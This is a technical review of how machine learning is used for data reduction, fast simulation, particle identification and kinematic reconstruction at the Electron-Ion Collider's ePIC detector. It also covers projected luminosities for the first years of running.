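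A different figure appears in Ragoni, Seger and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning opportunities for online and offline tagging*. They assume 100 gigabytes of raw data a second, which is 800 gigabits, and a tenfold reduction. The 800 gigabits doesn't match any stage in ePIC's own estimates. After the reduction, however, 80 gigabits a second remain, close to what ePIC plans to record. Thirty weeks a year at 50 percent uptime is 9.07 million seconds, and 10 gigabytes a second for that long gives the paper's total of 91 petabytes a year. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

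Battaglieri and colleagues expect about 70 petabytes of raw data in an early year, which nearly matches the figure implied by their other assumptions. Thirty weeks at 60 percent efficiency is 10.9 million seconds, and they expect the data rate to average about half the maximum of 100 gigabits per second. An average of 6.25 gigabytes per second would produce 68 petabytes a year, compared with 136 petabytes at the maximum rate.

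The total storage is much larger, about 350 petabytes for one year of data, according to Diefenthaler's February talk. Two copies of the raw data take up 140 petabytes, simulated collisions about 100, and two rounds of reconstruction about 20. Copies at other computing centers may account for the rest. Processing that year's data would take about a million processor cores a full year, so computing could limit ePIC's physics as much as storage does.

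### When noise outweighs the collisions

A silicon light sensor must respond to a single photon, which releases one electron and starts an avalanche of others. Heat can also release an electron, producing an identical pulse called a dark count. Cooling the sensors to −40 °C suppresses most dark counts, but radiation damage to the silicon increases them. Heating the sensors between runs repairs only part of the damage. ePIC (2024) gives an expected starting rate of 1,500 dark counts a second for each dRICH sensor, rising to as many as 300,000. Most other sensor types in the detector stay below about 350 a second.

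The dRICH has 319,488 sensors. At 300,000 dark counts a second each, they would produce 96 billion false hits a second, or about 970 in every 10-nanosecond clock tick. At the maximum collision rate, that would be about 190,000 false hits per collision.

Perticaroli, Ammendola and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Online Data Reduction with Spiking Neural Networks* that this would amount to 6.8 terabits a second. That is more than three times the 2 terabits that Diefenthaler gives for the whole detector, so the two estimates must be for different conditions. If each hit takes 64 bits and all of the noise comes from the dRICH, Diefenthaler's 1.6 terabits correspond to about 78,000 dark counts per sensor, a quarter of the worst case. The lower estimate may therefore be for less damaged sensors, or for data from which the chips have already discarded some hits. Barbosa and colleagues use 10 terabits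 a second as the rough scale of the system, which leaves room for the worst case.

Background from the beams can also produce more data than the collisions. According to ePIC (2026), synchrotron radiation in the innermost silicon tracker alone produces nearly 450 gigabits of data a second at the highest luminosity with 18 GeV electrons, seven times the collision data. This is mainly a problem for the later 18 GeV upgrade.

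Data volume is a more immediate problem for the small detectors along the outgoing electron beam. Electrons often radiate a photon as they pass a proton, so these detectors can record up to 18 tracks in a single crossing. Physicists need the counts to measure luminosity, but they don't need every hit. The aggregation boards will add up the counts for each bunch, and software will reduce the detailed data from as much as 150 gigabits a second to about one.

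### Filtering the dRICH on programmable chips

Each of the dRICH's 30 aggregation boards can send out 100 gigabits a second but would receive about 226 in the worst case. Perticaroli and colleagues aim to cut the data at least fivefold, to leave a safe margin. Their method identifies crossings in which the dRICH recorded only noise and discards its data from them.

The team uses timing to separate real Cherenkov photons from dark counts. Photons from one collision arrive within about 2 nanoseconds of each other, while dark counts are spread evenly over the 10 nanoseconds between crossings. The team divides this time into 1.27-nanosecond intervals and groups the sensors into units of 256. A unit sends a pulse only if at least two of its sensors fire in the same interval.

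At the worst noise level, a unit has on average 256 × 300,000 × 1.27 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.098 false hits per interval. The chance of two or more is

P = 1 − e^(−0.098) × (1 + 0.098) = 0.0045

With eight intervals per crossing, a unit sends a false pulse in about 3.5 percent of crossings, so the 1,248 units together send about 44 false pulses per crossing in place of 970 false hits. This simple rule involves no learning, but Perticaroli and colleagues credit it with the largest part of the reduction in what the network has to process.

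A spiking neural network then classifies the pattern of pulses. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its input, which decays over time, and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Each of the 30 aggregation boards runs a small network on data from its own 42 units and sends four outputs to another board, called the Trigger Processor, which combines them and classifies the crossing. ePIC has no hardware trigger for the detector as a whole, but the dRICH would in effect have one of its own.

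In simulation, at every noise level from 25,000 to 300,000 dark counts, the system kept over 94 percent of crossings with real light and rejected at least 80 percent of those with only noise. Nearly all crossings contain only noise, so rejecting 80 percent of those cuts the data by a factor of about five. The remaining data would still include roughly 40 noise-only crossings for each collision.

Hardware speed is a bigger obstacle. The team ran one board's share of the network on an FPGA and measured 1.7 million crossings a second, but the collider needs about 100 million. One copy uses 1.8 percent of the chip's logic, so the 59 copies needed to keep up would take slightly more logic than the chip has. The test used 32-bit numbers, but in simulations 4-bit numbers work nearly as well, and using them should make each copy much smaller. Most of the lost time goes to signals that synchronize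 the parts of the network, and the team plans to remove many of these signals.

The network normally takes ten steps to classify a crossing. If it stops as soon as one answer leads, it takes about two steps on average, but it keeps about 3 percentage points less of the signal and rejects about 3 points less of the noise. That would put it below the 80 percent target at some noise levels. The team has not yet measured the total delay in nanoseconds. Each board must store its data until the answer arrives, which takes about 28 kilobytes of memory per microsecond of waiting.

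The main candidate for the real detector is a more conventional neural network that uses the number of hits in each unit, not their exact timing. *Online AI-based distributed data reduction for the dual-radiator RICH detector* describes this design, which is meant to reduce the data at least tenfold with the same arrangement of 30 boards and a Trigger Processor. In a test with 200,000 simulated crossings, half of which contained only noise, the network kept about 95 percent of the signal at the worst noise level (Rossi, 2026). The two networks therefore keep about the same share of the signal, and the extra timing information has yet to show a clear advantage.

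Even a tenfold reduction would leave too much data to store. A fivefold reduction would cut 6.8 terabits a second to 1.36 terabits, while Diefenthaler's estimate allows 41 gigabits for all recorded noise. The online computers would then have to reduce the data by another factor of 33. They could do this without a neural network by keeping dRICH hits only when other parts of ePIC also show a collision. Keeping only the one crossing in 180 that contains a collision would reduce the dRICH noise from 6.8 terabits to about 38 gigabits a second, just within the allowance. The plan therefore relies on almost perfect selection if the sensors ever become as noisy as the worst case.

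### Finding collisions after the data are safe

Software still has to find the collisions in the recorded stream. At the highest rates, one 0.665-millisecond time frame contains about 300 collisions and 2 million background events, according to ePIC's *E0-E1 Interface*. The background count averages 30 per crossing, so it probably includes very small signals such as single X-rays.

One method divides the frame into slices of about 20 nanoseconds and searches for slices with enough hits in several detectors. It then checks whether the hits form tracks that meet at a point. Some silicon sensors collect signals over 2 to 8 microseconds, much longer than a slice, so the software has to process neighboring slices together.

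A second method uses machine learning to remove background hits from the tracker data. Physicists first tried to classify hits one by one, but a single background hit looks just like a real one. They now use a neural network to find the moment of the collision, then filter the hits around that moment. On simulated data, this kept 99 percent of the real hits and made track finding up to 6.5 times faster.

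Barbosa and colleagues report that the filter already runs inside ePIC's reconstruction software and takes about 12 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor. Each simulated frame covers only 2 microseconds, so keeping up with live data would take about 6,000 processor cores. That is less than 1 percent of the computing ePIC expects to need, and faster tracking could easily save more computing than the filter uses. The filter also works on data that both laboratories have already archived, so if it removes the wrong hits, physicists can run a better version later.

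### Compression and tagging

Neural networks can also compress data. In an autoencoder, an encoder turns the detector signals into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the signals from that list. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, but some detail is lost.

*Variable Rate Neural Compression for Sparse Detector Data* (2024) applies this method to sPHENIX's time projection chamber, a gas-filled tracker that produced terabits of data a second. *Variational Autoencoders for At-Source Data Reduction and Anomaly Detection* (2024) puts the encoder on the chip of a silicon pixel detector and reduces the data to 15.4 percent of their original size. The remaining work on this encoder is to compare it with conventional compression and show that suitable hardware can survive in a collider.

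*Precision QCD with the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026) calls AI-based compression essential for the EIC's "unprecedented data rates". That seems too strong. Ragoni and colleagues list a sustained rate to storage of 90 gigabytes a second for ALICE, a heavy-ion experiment at the LHC. This is 720 gigabits a second, six times ePIC's planned rate. ePIC has no time projection chamber, and its main difficulty is discarding false hits. An autoencoder would only compress them.

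Ragoni and colleagues tested another use, tagging collisions by type before reconstruction. They simulated a simplified detector with a central cylinder and two flat end pieces, and gave a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) nine yes-or-no facts about each event, such as whether particles had hit at least five modules of the cylinder. It separated events with only a few particles from more complicated ones almost perfectly. But the types looked very different and the simulation was idealized, as the team acknowledges, so the result is weak evidence of how well tagging would work among 970 false hits per crossing. At ePIC, tags would be most useful for sending interesting collisions to the front of the processing queue, without risking the loss of the others.

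### What a filter could lose

Battaglieri and colleagues warn that an error in any processing before archiving can lose data permanently. For example, if the dRICH filter mistakes a collision for noise, the tracker and calorimeters still record the particles, but the information needed to tell fast pions from kaons is lost. At the maximum collision rate, a filter that keeps 94 percent of signal crossings could lose this information for up to 30,000 collisions a second.

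The filter most easily misses crossings with little light, which matters more than a random loss would. Perticaroli and colleagues found that some real crossings produce no pulses at all, so their network cannot recover them. Most of these contain beam background, but particles of interest can also produce little light. Just above the momentum at which kaons begin to emit light in the gas, they produce fewer photons than pions do. Suppose the filter keeps 96 percent of collisions with a pion at that momentum and 90 percent of those with a kaon. If there are 100 kaons for every 1,000 pions, physicists will count 90 kaons and 960 pions, so the kaon-to-pion ratio they measure will be 6 percent too low.

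Spin measurements are safer because a filter that loses the same share of collisions for both spin directions leaves the comparison between them unchanged. ePIC also varies the bunch at which each time frame starts, so that losses at the edges of frames don't always affect the same spin direction.

ePIC plans to always keep a fraction of the raw data alongside the filtered version, so that physicists can measure the losses by running the filter on this sample and checking what it would have discarded. If the filter keeps a share p of N real collisions, the error on p is √(p(1 − p)/N). Measuring 94 percent to within 0.1 percentage points therefore takes about 56,000 collisions. With one crossing in 1,000 left unfiltered, ePIC would collect that many in under two minutes at the maximum collision rate.

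For a type of collision that occurs once in a million collisions, the same check would take three and a half years of continuous running. Keeping a larger sample would shorten that time, but unfiltered dRICH data from 1 percent of crossings would come to 68 gigabits a second in the worst case, more than all the collision data. For rare processes, physicists will have to rely on simulation or on more common collisions that look similar in the dRICH.

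The simulated noise may also be too simple. Perticaroli and colleagues assume that each sensor fires independently, but in real silicon sensors, light from one avalanche can leak into a neighbor and set it off. A filter that looks for sensors firing together would be especially sensitive to this. Moving the filter closer to the sensors, which the team suggests for the longer term, would also expose it to radiation. Geminiani and colleagues estimate that, across the dRICH's readout boards, radiation will flip a bit of the main FPGAs' configuration memory every 2.4 minutes. They plan to use a second chip on each board to repair these errors.

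ePIC's *E0-E1 Interface* says that AI is "not a project requirement" for data acquisition but could be very useful. The group wants large language models to read monitoring data and logs, and perhaps eventually to control parts of a run. Under the draft rules, a model could recommend a change, a person or a fixed policy would approve it, and the detector's own control system would enforce the safety limits. ePIC has not yet built a prototype that sends commands from the host laboratories back to the detector.

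If a serious problem appears, the timing system can still supply a hardware trigger. For the first few years, the two laboratories will archive everything the online computers send them, and any new filters will run without deleting data. The dRICH will also produce much less noise then. At 1,500 dark counts per sensor, the noise would come to about 34 gigabits a second, which ePIC could record in full alongside the early collisions. Physicists could use this period to test the dRICH filter on real data before relying on it. They may not have long, because once the noise roughly tripled, it would fill the 100-gigabit stream.

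## Simulating and reconstructing collisions with neural networks

For an early year of running, ePIC expects to store about 100 petabytes of simulated collisions, more than one full copy of the real data. Physicists need these simulations to work out how often the detector misses or mislabels a particle. The Geant4 software produces them slowly because it follows each particle step by step through the detector. Neural networks can imitate its output much faster, and they can also reconstruct particles from detector signals. Nearly all the evidence on how well these networks work for the EIC comes from simulated data, so the most useful check comes from another experiment.

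### A pion and a kaon in a bar of silica

Cherenkov detectors are especially slow to simulate. The one in ePIC's barrel, the high-performance DIRC (hpDIRC), consists of long bars of fused silica, a very pure glass. A charged particle crossing a bar emits light, which bounces along inside the bar until it reaches an array of 6,144 pixels. Geant4 has to calculate every bounce for hundreds of photons per particle, including the many that never reach a pixel.

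The detector's main job is to tell pions from kaons. The light's angle follows from cos θ = 1/(nβ). A particle with momentum p and mass m has β = p/√(p² + m²), with both in GeV, so

cos θ = √(1 + m²/p²) / n

Fused silica has a refractive index n of about 1.47. For a pion (0.140 GeV) and a kaon (0.494 GeV) with a momentum of 6 GeV/c, this gives

pion: cos θ = 1.00027/1.47 = 0.6805, so θ = 47.12°

kaon: cos θ = 1.00338/1.47 = 0.6826, so θ = 46.96°

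The difference is 2.9 milliradians, about a sixth of a degree. It shrinks roughly as 1/p², from 12 milliradians at 3 GeV/c to 1.3 at 9 GeV/c. On the sensors, the two patterns of light are only a few pixels apart.

One particle produces too few hits to show the whole pattern, so physicists simulate many pions and many kaons with the same momentum and direction to get a reference pattern for each. They then calculate which pattern better fits the observed hits. A single photon is weak evidence, but if each of 40 photons is 1.2 times as likely under the kaon pattern as under the pion pattern, the combined odds are 1.2⁴⁰, or nearly 1,500 to 1, in favor of a kaon. The method needs reference patterns for every momentum and direction, and Geant4 is too slow to produce them all.

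### Learning to imitate Geant4

*Generative Models for Fast Simulation of Cherenkov Detectors at the Electron-Ion Collider* (Giroux, Martinez and Fanelli, 2025) compares five kinds of generative network trained on Geant4 simulations of about five million pions and five million kaons. The best was a normalizing flow. It draws random numbers from a distribution with a known formula, then shifts and stretches them in 20 adjustable steps to produce a photon's position and arrival time. How much it stretches them depends on the pion's or kaon's momentum and direction.

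Every step is reversible, so the program can run a Geant4 photon backwards through the flow and calculate how probable the flow would have made it. In the simplest flow, the arrival time is t = a + bz, where z comes from a standard bell curve φ. The probability density of t is then

φ((t − a)/b) / b

Suppose a is 20 nanoseconds and Geant4 produces photons at 21 and 26 nanoseconds. The product of their densities is 0.176 × 0.0022, or about 0.0004, when b = 2, and 0.097 × 0.032, or about 0.0031, when b = 4. The wider setting makes this pair about eight times as probable, so training moves b towards 4. The real training adjusts all the flow's settings this way, using millions of photons. A lookup table supplies the number of photons for each particle, and the program redraws any photon that lands in a gap between sensors.

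The flow took about 2 microseconds per detected photon and Geant4 about 2,000. That comparison favors the flow, which ran on a graphics processor while Geant4 ran on a single processor core. Giroux and colleagues say that a few hundred cores running Geant4 would match the flow's speed. For whole particles, the speed-up was closer to tenfold. In *FastDIRC*, Hardin and Williams (2016) described a conventional program, with no neural network, that simulates this type of detector more than 10,000 times faster than Geant4. Giroux and colleagues adopted its method of identifying particles but did not compare their flow's speed with that of its simulator.

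When the team gave a particle-identification program the flow's output instead of Geant4's, its performance over the full range of momenta and angles stayed within about 1 percent of its usual level. The difference was larger in a harder test at fixed momenta. There, reference patterns from the flow separated pions from kaons less well than Geant4's did, though they came close to the 3σ separation that the EIC requires at 6 GeV/c. The flow smooths sharp edges, and even a little smoothing makes two patterns overlap when they are only a few pixels apart.

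The flow was least accurate for unusual photons, such as those that arrive very late, because it had few examples to learn from. It also missed a "kaleidoscopic" effect in which particles that cross a bar near its readout end light up some pixels more than their neighbors. Unusual cases like these matter for estimating how often pions are mistaken for kaons. Giroux and colleagues accept that these networks may not be able to replace Geant4, which is still needed to generate their training data. Their simulation also left out the magnetic field and sensor noise, and sent every particle through the middle of a bar.

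### One model for several tasks

Giroux and Fanelli (2025), in *Towards Foundation Models for Experimental Readout Systems Combining Discrete and Continuous Data*, used a different kind of network, a transformer, which is the design behind large language models. It generates a particle's hits one after another, as a language model generates words. At each step it chooses one of 6,144 pixels and one of 5,920 arrival times. Using two separate lists avoids a single vocabulary of 36 million combinations. Once the network has learned to generate hits, physicists can also adapt it to identify particles or remove noise, so Giroux and Fanelli call it a foundation model.

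As a simulator, the transformer captured the kaleidoscopic effect better than the flow but separated pions from kaons less well. It did better at identification, with more than 3σ of separation at 6 GeV/c. At 3 GeV/c it roughly doubled the flow's separation, but pions and kaons are already easy to tell apart at that momentum. Starting from the pretrained network sped up training for identification and slightly improved the result. It did not help with noise removal, probably because that task depends on each hit's immediate surroundings rather than the whole pattern.

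In *Application of a Mixture of Experts-based Foundation Model to the GlueX DIRC*, Fanelli, Giroux and colleagues (2026) then trained the same design for a similar detector at GlueX, a running experiment at Jefferson Lab. They tested every method on particles simulated with Geant4 and compared the methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen kaon gets a more kaon-like score than a randomly chosen pion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

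| Method | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional lookup table | None | 0.871 |
| Image network | Geant4 | 0.932 |
| Normalizing flow | Geant4 | 0.933 |
| Foundation model, not pretrained | Geant4 | 0.935 |
| Foundation model, pretrained | Geant4 | 0.952 |
| Foundation model, not pretrained | The model's own simulated particles | 0.904 |

The conventional lookup table ranked a pion above a kaon 13 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the pretrained model. However, the GlueX comparison left out a stronger conventional method. Hardin and Williams had reported that their program gave angles about 30 percent more precise than existing methods did.

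The last row shows how much information the fast simulation loses. Most of the loss was above 3 GeV/c, where the patterns nearly coincide. The generated patterns were also visibly worse in a bar that few training particles had crossed. Fanelli and colleagues had only about 700,000 particles of each kind. They have good reason to expect that more data would help, but they have not yet shown that it does. They also used only simulated particles, although GlueX has real ones.

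*Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026) presents the EIC as a place to test AI throughout an experiment. The paper describes a vision for physicists and funding agencies, and so far there are measured results only for individual tasks.

### Finding tracks and measuring showers

To reconstruct a charged particle's track, software has to decide which hits belong together and then fit a curve through them to get the momentum. Grouping the hits is the hard part because there are so many combinations. With six layers of sensors and ten hits in each, there are a million ways to pick one hit per layer, and with 20 hits in each there are 64 million. Conventional programs discard most of these early but still slow down as the number of particles grows, according to *Geometric GNNs for Charged Particle Tracking at GlueX*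 (2025). A graph neural network instead scores each possible link between hits in neighboring layers, and chains of high-scoring links become tracks. There are only 500 possible links with ten hits per layer and 2,000 with 20.

This problem is more extreme at ALICE, where a single head-on collision produces thousands of particles. In October 2025 it began using a neural network on live data to find the small clusters of signals that make up tracks, according to *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026). The network also estimates the probability that each cluster is noise. A typical EIC collision produces only about ten particles, so ePIC has less to gain from faster grouping than from removing background hits.

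Calorimeter software has to group signals into showers, one for each particle. *Machine Learning Power Week 2023* (Al Halabi, Bajdel and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-day contest in which seven teams, mostly of graduate students, tackled this problem for ePIC's hadron calorimeter at the proton end. They had 50,000 simulated training events, each with about 20 particles. Teams scored higher when each group contained signals from only one particle and when each particle's signals were all in one group. High-energy signals counted for more.

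A conventional method modeled on that of CMS, an LHC experiment, scored 0.955 out of 1, and only one entry did worse. Most of the learned methods therefore beat it on the same simulated data, but the team that entered the conventional method had not tuned it. Another team used a conventional algorithm normally used to group particles into jets. Al Halabi and colleagues point out that the simulation left out the calorimeter in front, where many showers begin, so the real task will be harder.

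Networks can also improve the energy measurement. Electrons and photons carry part of the energy in a hadron's shower, and their share varies from one shower to the next. Suppose a calorimeter registers all of their energy but only 80 percent of the rest. A 100 GeV neutron would then read as 86 GeV if their share is 30 percent and as 92 GeV if it is 60 percent. A single conversion factor can't correct both readings, but the shower's shape gives a clue to its composition. *Design and Simulation of a SiPM-on-Tile ZDC for the future EIC* (Milton, 2024) uses graph networks in this way to estimate the energy and angle of neutral particles that leave almost parallel to the proton beam.

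### Naming the particle

At ePIC's electron end, a Cherenkov detector called the pfRICH is meant to separate pions, kaons and protons at momenta up to 7 GeV/c. In *Hybrid Machine-Learning Particle Identification for the ePIC Proximity-Focusing RICH*, Dongwi, Naïm and colleagues (2025) trained a set of decision trees to tell these three particles and electrons apart, using simulated particles with momenta of 1 to 12 GeV/c. The trees identified 95 percent of the particles correctly, including 94.1 percent of pions and 96.6 percent of kaons.

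The trees received eight ordinary quantities, of which the Cherenkov angle and the momentum mattered most, plus 64 numbers that an image network computed from the pattern of hits. Removing the image network made no significant difference on these data, because the angle already contained most of the information needed.

Dongwi and colleagues also used unusually clean data, simulating one particle at a time and removing background hits before training. In nearly half of real collisions with y above 0.7, at least one other charged particle is near the scattered electron, and the rings can overlap. An image network may be more useful for these collisions, but the team has not yet tested this or compared its method with the conventional one on the same data. It calls its results above 7 GeV/c a best case.

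An accuracy of 95 percent can also be misleading, because the test contained similar numbers of each particle. Suppose a real sample has 1,000 pions and 100 kaons, and 5 percent of the pions are misidentified as kaons. The program would report 50 false kaons alongside 97 real ones, so about a third of the reported kaons would be pions. Physicists can subtract the false kaons only if they know the misidentification rate accurately.

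### Estimating x and Q² from the whole collision

The scattered electron gives poor values of x when y is small, so physicists turn to the debris. The Jacquet–Blondel method, which they used at HERA, adds up E − p_z for every particle in the debris, where p_z is the particle's momentum along the proton's direction:

y = Σ(E − p_z) / 2E_beam

Here E_beam is the energy of the incoming electron. The double-angle method uses only the directions of the electron and the debris, so it is less sensitive to errors in the energy scale.

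Combining methods can be more accurate than using any one alone. At y = 0.05, a 2 percent error in the electron's energy gives a 38 percent error in y. If the debris gives y with a 15 percent error, the best weighted average puts 87 percent of the weight on the debris and has a 14 percent error. At y = 0.5, the same energy error gives only a 2 percent error in y, so if the debris error is still 15 percent, the electron gets 98 percent of the weight. A neural network can learn such weights from simulated collisions for every combination of energies and angles.

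It can also account for photons that the electron radiates before the collision. The total E − p_z of the electron and debris should equal twice the electron beam energy, or 18 GeV for a 9 GeV beam. If the total is only 16 GeV, the electron probably radiated 1 GeV, and the formulas should use 8 GeV as the electron's energy.

In *Deeply Learning Deep Inelastic Scattering Kinematics* (2021), networks beat the conventional methods over a wide range of x and Q² on simulated collisions in ZEUS, one of HERA's detectors. *ELUQuant* (2023) adds an error estimate for each collision and compares its results with the electron, double-angle and Jacquet–Blondel methods. Neither paper used ePIC's current simulation, so it is still unknown how much a network would improve on the conventional methods there.

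### Electrons at CLAS12

CLAS12 is a Jefferson Lab experiment that fires electrons of up to 11 GeV at a stationary target. Neural networks there already remove noise from the tracker, select likely tracks and fill in missing segments. They have increased the share of tracks found by up to 50 percent for some reactions and cut tracking time by about 30 percent. Since 2023 a faster version has run during data taking, but it does not identify particles.

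In *Online Electron Reconstruction at CLAS12*, Tyson and Gavalian (2025) added electron identification and tested it on recorded data. One network predicts where each track should hit the calorimeter, usually to within one strip. Another combines the signals from those strips, the light in a Cherenkov counter and the track's position into a score between 0 and 1. Tracks that score above a chosen threshold count as electrons.

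Tyson and Gavalian tested the network against the laboratory's slower conventional program. The network's efficiency, the share of real electrons it accepted, was close to 100 percent. Its purity, the share of accepted particles that were electrons, was above 75 percent and rose to 90 percent or more at high momentum. But they had also used the conventional program to label the training data, so the comparison could not reveal errors that the two programs shared.

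An independent check used collisions that produced two pions and an undetected proton. Conservation of energy and momentum gives the mass of the missing particle. If it matches the proton's mass, the track assumed to be the electron's almost certainly was, regardless of how either program classified it. The conventional program missed about 7 percent of these electrons, mainly near the edges of the calorimeter, where part of the shower leaks out, and the network had learned to make most of the same mistakes.

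Tyson and Gavalian then added training examples that did not depend on the old labels. Some electrons radiate a photon on their way through the detector, and the photon lands close by in a recognizable position. When these electrons made up a third of the electron examples, the efficiency rose above 99 percent even at the edges, and the purity was about 81 percent. The program would accept about 990 of every 1,000 real electrons, along with some 230 other particles. As a second filter behind the existing trigger, it would reduce the number of recorded events by 40 percent. The earlier version would have reduced it by 57 percent, partly by discarding good electrons.

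The trigger accepts about 20,000 events a second, and the two networks could process more than that on one laptop core, not counting the tracking. If ePIC's collisions took no longer to process, 25 such cores would handle its maximum rate. The purity would be good enough for monitoring a run or choosing which collisions to examine first. A final analysis at ePIC needs much stricter selection, because only about one pion in 10,000 can be allowed to pass as an electron. Tyson and Gavalian had not yet used the identification live, and they expect it to need monitoring and perhaps retraining as the detector ages or the temperature and pressure change.

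### When the simulation is wrong

CLAS12's physicists found their labeling error because they had real collisions to check against. ePIC's won't have any until the 2030s, and a small flaw in the simulation could matter a great deal. Suppose the refractive index of the real silica is higher than the simulated value by 0.001. From cos θ = 1/(nβ), the angle changes by

Δθ = Δn / (n²β sin θ) = 0.001 / (1.47² × 0.73) = 0.6 milliradians

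At 6 GeV/c, that shift is a fifth of the gap between pions and kaons. If the detector separates them by 3σ and the software puts the cutoff halfway, about 7 percent of kaons should be misidentified as pions without the shift, and about 20 percent with it. Testing the network on simulated data would still give 7 percent.

Physicists can correct this kind of error using particles identified by other means. For example, a short-lived neutral kaon often decays into two pions, which can be identified by their combined mass, without any Cherenkov light. If the error is about 1 milliradian per particle, averaging over 100 such pions reduces it to 0.1 milliradians. But the correction may vary across the detector. For their table of photon numbers, Giroux and colleagues divided the hpDIRC's range into about 12,000 cells, each covering 1 degree and 0.1 GeV/c. Calibrating every cell with 100 pions would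 take 1.2 million pions, and the cells that few particles reach would take the longest to fill. A network's simulation is also likely to be least accurate in those cells.

Some checks are possible before the EIC runs. *Calibration of an Irradiated Prototype for the EIC Zero-Degree Calorimeter* (2025) lists prototype tests that include one with 4 GeV positrons at Jefferson Lab and one in proton collisions at RHIC. These tests give real signals to compare with Geant4, but only from a small piece of one detector. Physicists can also add noise to the training data. *Readout and PID using AIML for SoLID High Background Cherenkov Detectors* (2026) describes mixing light from beam background into simulated pion and kaon events for SoLID, a detector planned at Jefferson Lab. This trains the network on noisy events before it is used on real data, though the noise is also simulated.

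Error estimates for individual collisions, like those in *ELUQuant*, help when a signal is weak or unlike the training data, but much less with the shifted refractive index. A kaon whose light comes out at a slightly larger angle looks like an ordinary simulated particle, so the network's error estimate should not increase. Physicists can train or test the network on simulations with several refractive indices and include the spread of the results in their errors, but this covers only the simulation flaws they thought to vary.

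Giroux and colleagues suggest training the generative networks directly on well-identified real particles once the EIC is running. The fast simulation would then learn the detector's true response, including effects missing from Geant4. It would still need enough well-identified particles, which are easiest to collect for common particle types at moderate momenta and hardest where the pion and kaon patterns nearly coincide.

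## What the first years of running can measure

Once the EIC runs, physicists will be able to check ePIC's simulations against real collisions, though the collider will at first deliver far fewer collisions than it is designed to. In August 2026, Abbott and colleagues projected what the detector could measure in roughly the first five years. Almost all of those projections use conventional methods.

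### The running plan

The electrons will have 9 GeV throughout, because the machine can deliver more luminosity in this phase at 9 GeV than at 10. Running will start with silver or similar medium-mass ions, which are easier to handle while operators are still learning to run the machine. Neither beam will be polarized in the first year. Polarized electrons come next, then protons with their spins pointing sideways, and finally protons with their spins along the beam. The plan includes deuterons and helium-3 mainly because they contain neutrons, which cannot circulate in a ring by themselves. With the deuteron data, physicists expect to reduce the uncertainty on the neutron's quark content near x = 0.005 from about 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

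The last column of this table gives the yearly figures from a December 2025 plan published in *2025 EIC-France Workshop* (Arleo, Bertone and colleagues, 2026).

| Beam | Energy per nucleon (GeV) | Luminosity, August 2026 (fb⁻¹) | Luminosity, December 2025 (fb⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 115 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Deuterons | 130 | 1.5 | 13.1 |
| Protons | 130 | 1.0 | 5.6–6.1 |
| Protons | 275 (250 in the older plan) | 2.5 | 7.1–10.6 |
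| Gold | 100 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Helium-3 | 166 | 1.5 | 9.8 |

The order could still change. In July, slides from the ePIC Collaboration (2026) reminded members that "we are not making a run plan".

A femtobarn is an area of 10⁻³⁹ square centimeters, so one inverse femtobarn (fb⁻¹) is 10³⁹ per square centimeter. Multiplying a run's total luminosity, in inverse femtobarns, by the cross-section of a process gives the number of events. A process with a cross-section of a million femtobarns (10⁻³³ square centimeters) would happen 2.5 million times in the 275 GeV proton run. If ePIC recorded 40 percent of these events, it would have a million, and the statistical error on the cross-section would be 0.1 percent. For nuclei, the table gives luminosity per nucleon, so one inverse femtobarn of gold data is only 1/197 of an inverse femtobarn of collisions with whole gold nuclei.

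Abbott and colleagues say that a year of polarized proton running would yield more data than HERA collected in its lifetime. That is true at 275 GeV, but the 130 GeV run would only roughly match the total from HERA's two main experiments.

### Why the luminosities are so low

The August figures assume electron bunches of 10 nC, compared with 28 nC in the final design. The smaller charge alone lowers the luminosity by a factor of 2.8. The figures also assume no cooling of the ion beams. As the proton beam spreads out, operators will gradually relax its focus at the collision point and adjust the electron beam to match. The figures assume 30 weeks of running a year with 80 percent uptime, and about two and a half hours for each refill.

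Thirty weeks of running at 80 percent is 14.5 million seconds. If collecting the 2.5 fb⁻¹ with 275 GeV protons takes one such year, the average luminosity will be 1.7 × 10³² per square centimeter per second, about three times HERA's peak. Roughly 9,000 collisions a second would then occur in ePIC, whose designers are preparing for 500,000.

For protons, deuterons and helium-3, the August luminosities are about three to nine times lower than those of December. The figures for silver and gold hardly changed. The decision to install the proton cooler later is a more likely cause than small electron bunches. Small bunches can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier plan that Reed (2025) presented had bunches of only 7 nC and was still expected to deliver 4 fb⁻¹ in a year with 250 GeV protons.

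### Quarks, gluons and the strong force

The quickest results bearing on the nucleon's mass will come from counting scattered electrons. Physicists sort the electrons by x and Q² and use the counts to work out how quarks and gluons share the proton's momentum. They can begin this work before they fully understand the rest of the detector.

Jiménez-López, Maple and colleagues (2025) made the projection in *Inclusive electron-proton measurement prospects in the Electron-Ion Collider early science stage*. They calculated the expected cross-sections from quark and gluon distributions fitted to HERA's data, then shifted each value by a random amount based on its expected error. Each point had an independent error of 1.9 percent, plus a 3.4 percent error shared by all the points at one beam energy. With 1 fb⁻¹ at each energy, statistical errors were negligible except at the highest x and Q². They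 then fitted the simulated EIC data together with HERA's real data.

The new data greatly reduced the uncertainty on valence up quarks at x above 0.1, and somewhat reduced the uncertainty on gluons. Abbott and colleagues' version of the fit also gives a value of about 0.116 for the strength of the strong force, α_s, with an experimental error of ±0.0007. That is about as precise as today's world average, but the error leaves out theoretical uncertainties. The full machine should reach ±0.0004. Abbott and colleagues say the work used the full ePIC simulation, but in the paper they cite for the details, the data points come from theory and assumed errors, not from simulated detector signals.

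The EIC's second, independent way of measuring gluons will be weak at first because it requires several beam energies. It uses the formula

σ_r = F₂ − F_L · y² / (1 + (1 − y)²)

where σ_r is the measured cross-section with known factors divided out. F₂ depends mainly on the quarks, while F_L is directly sensitive to gluons. Changing the beam energy changes y at the same x and Q², so measurements at two energies give two equations for the two unknowns.

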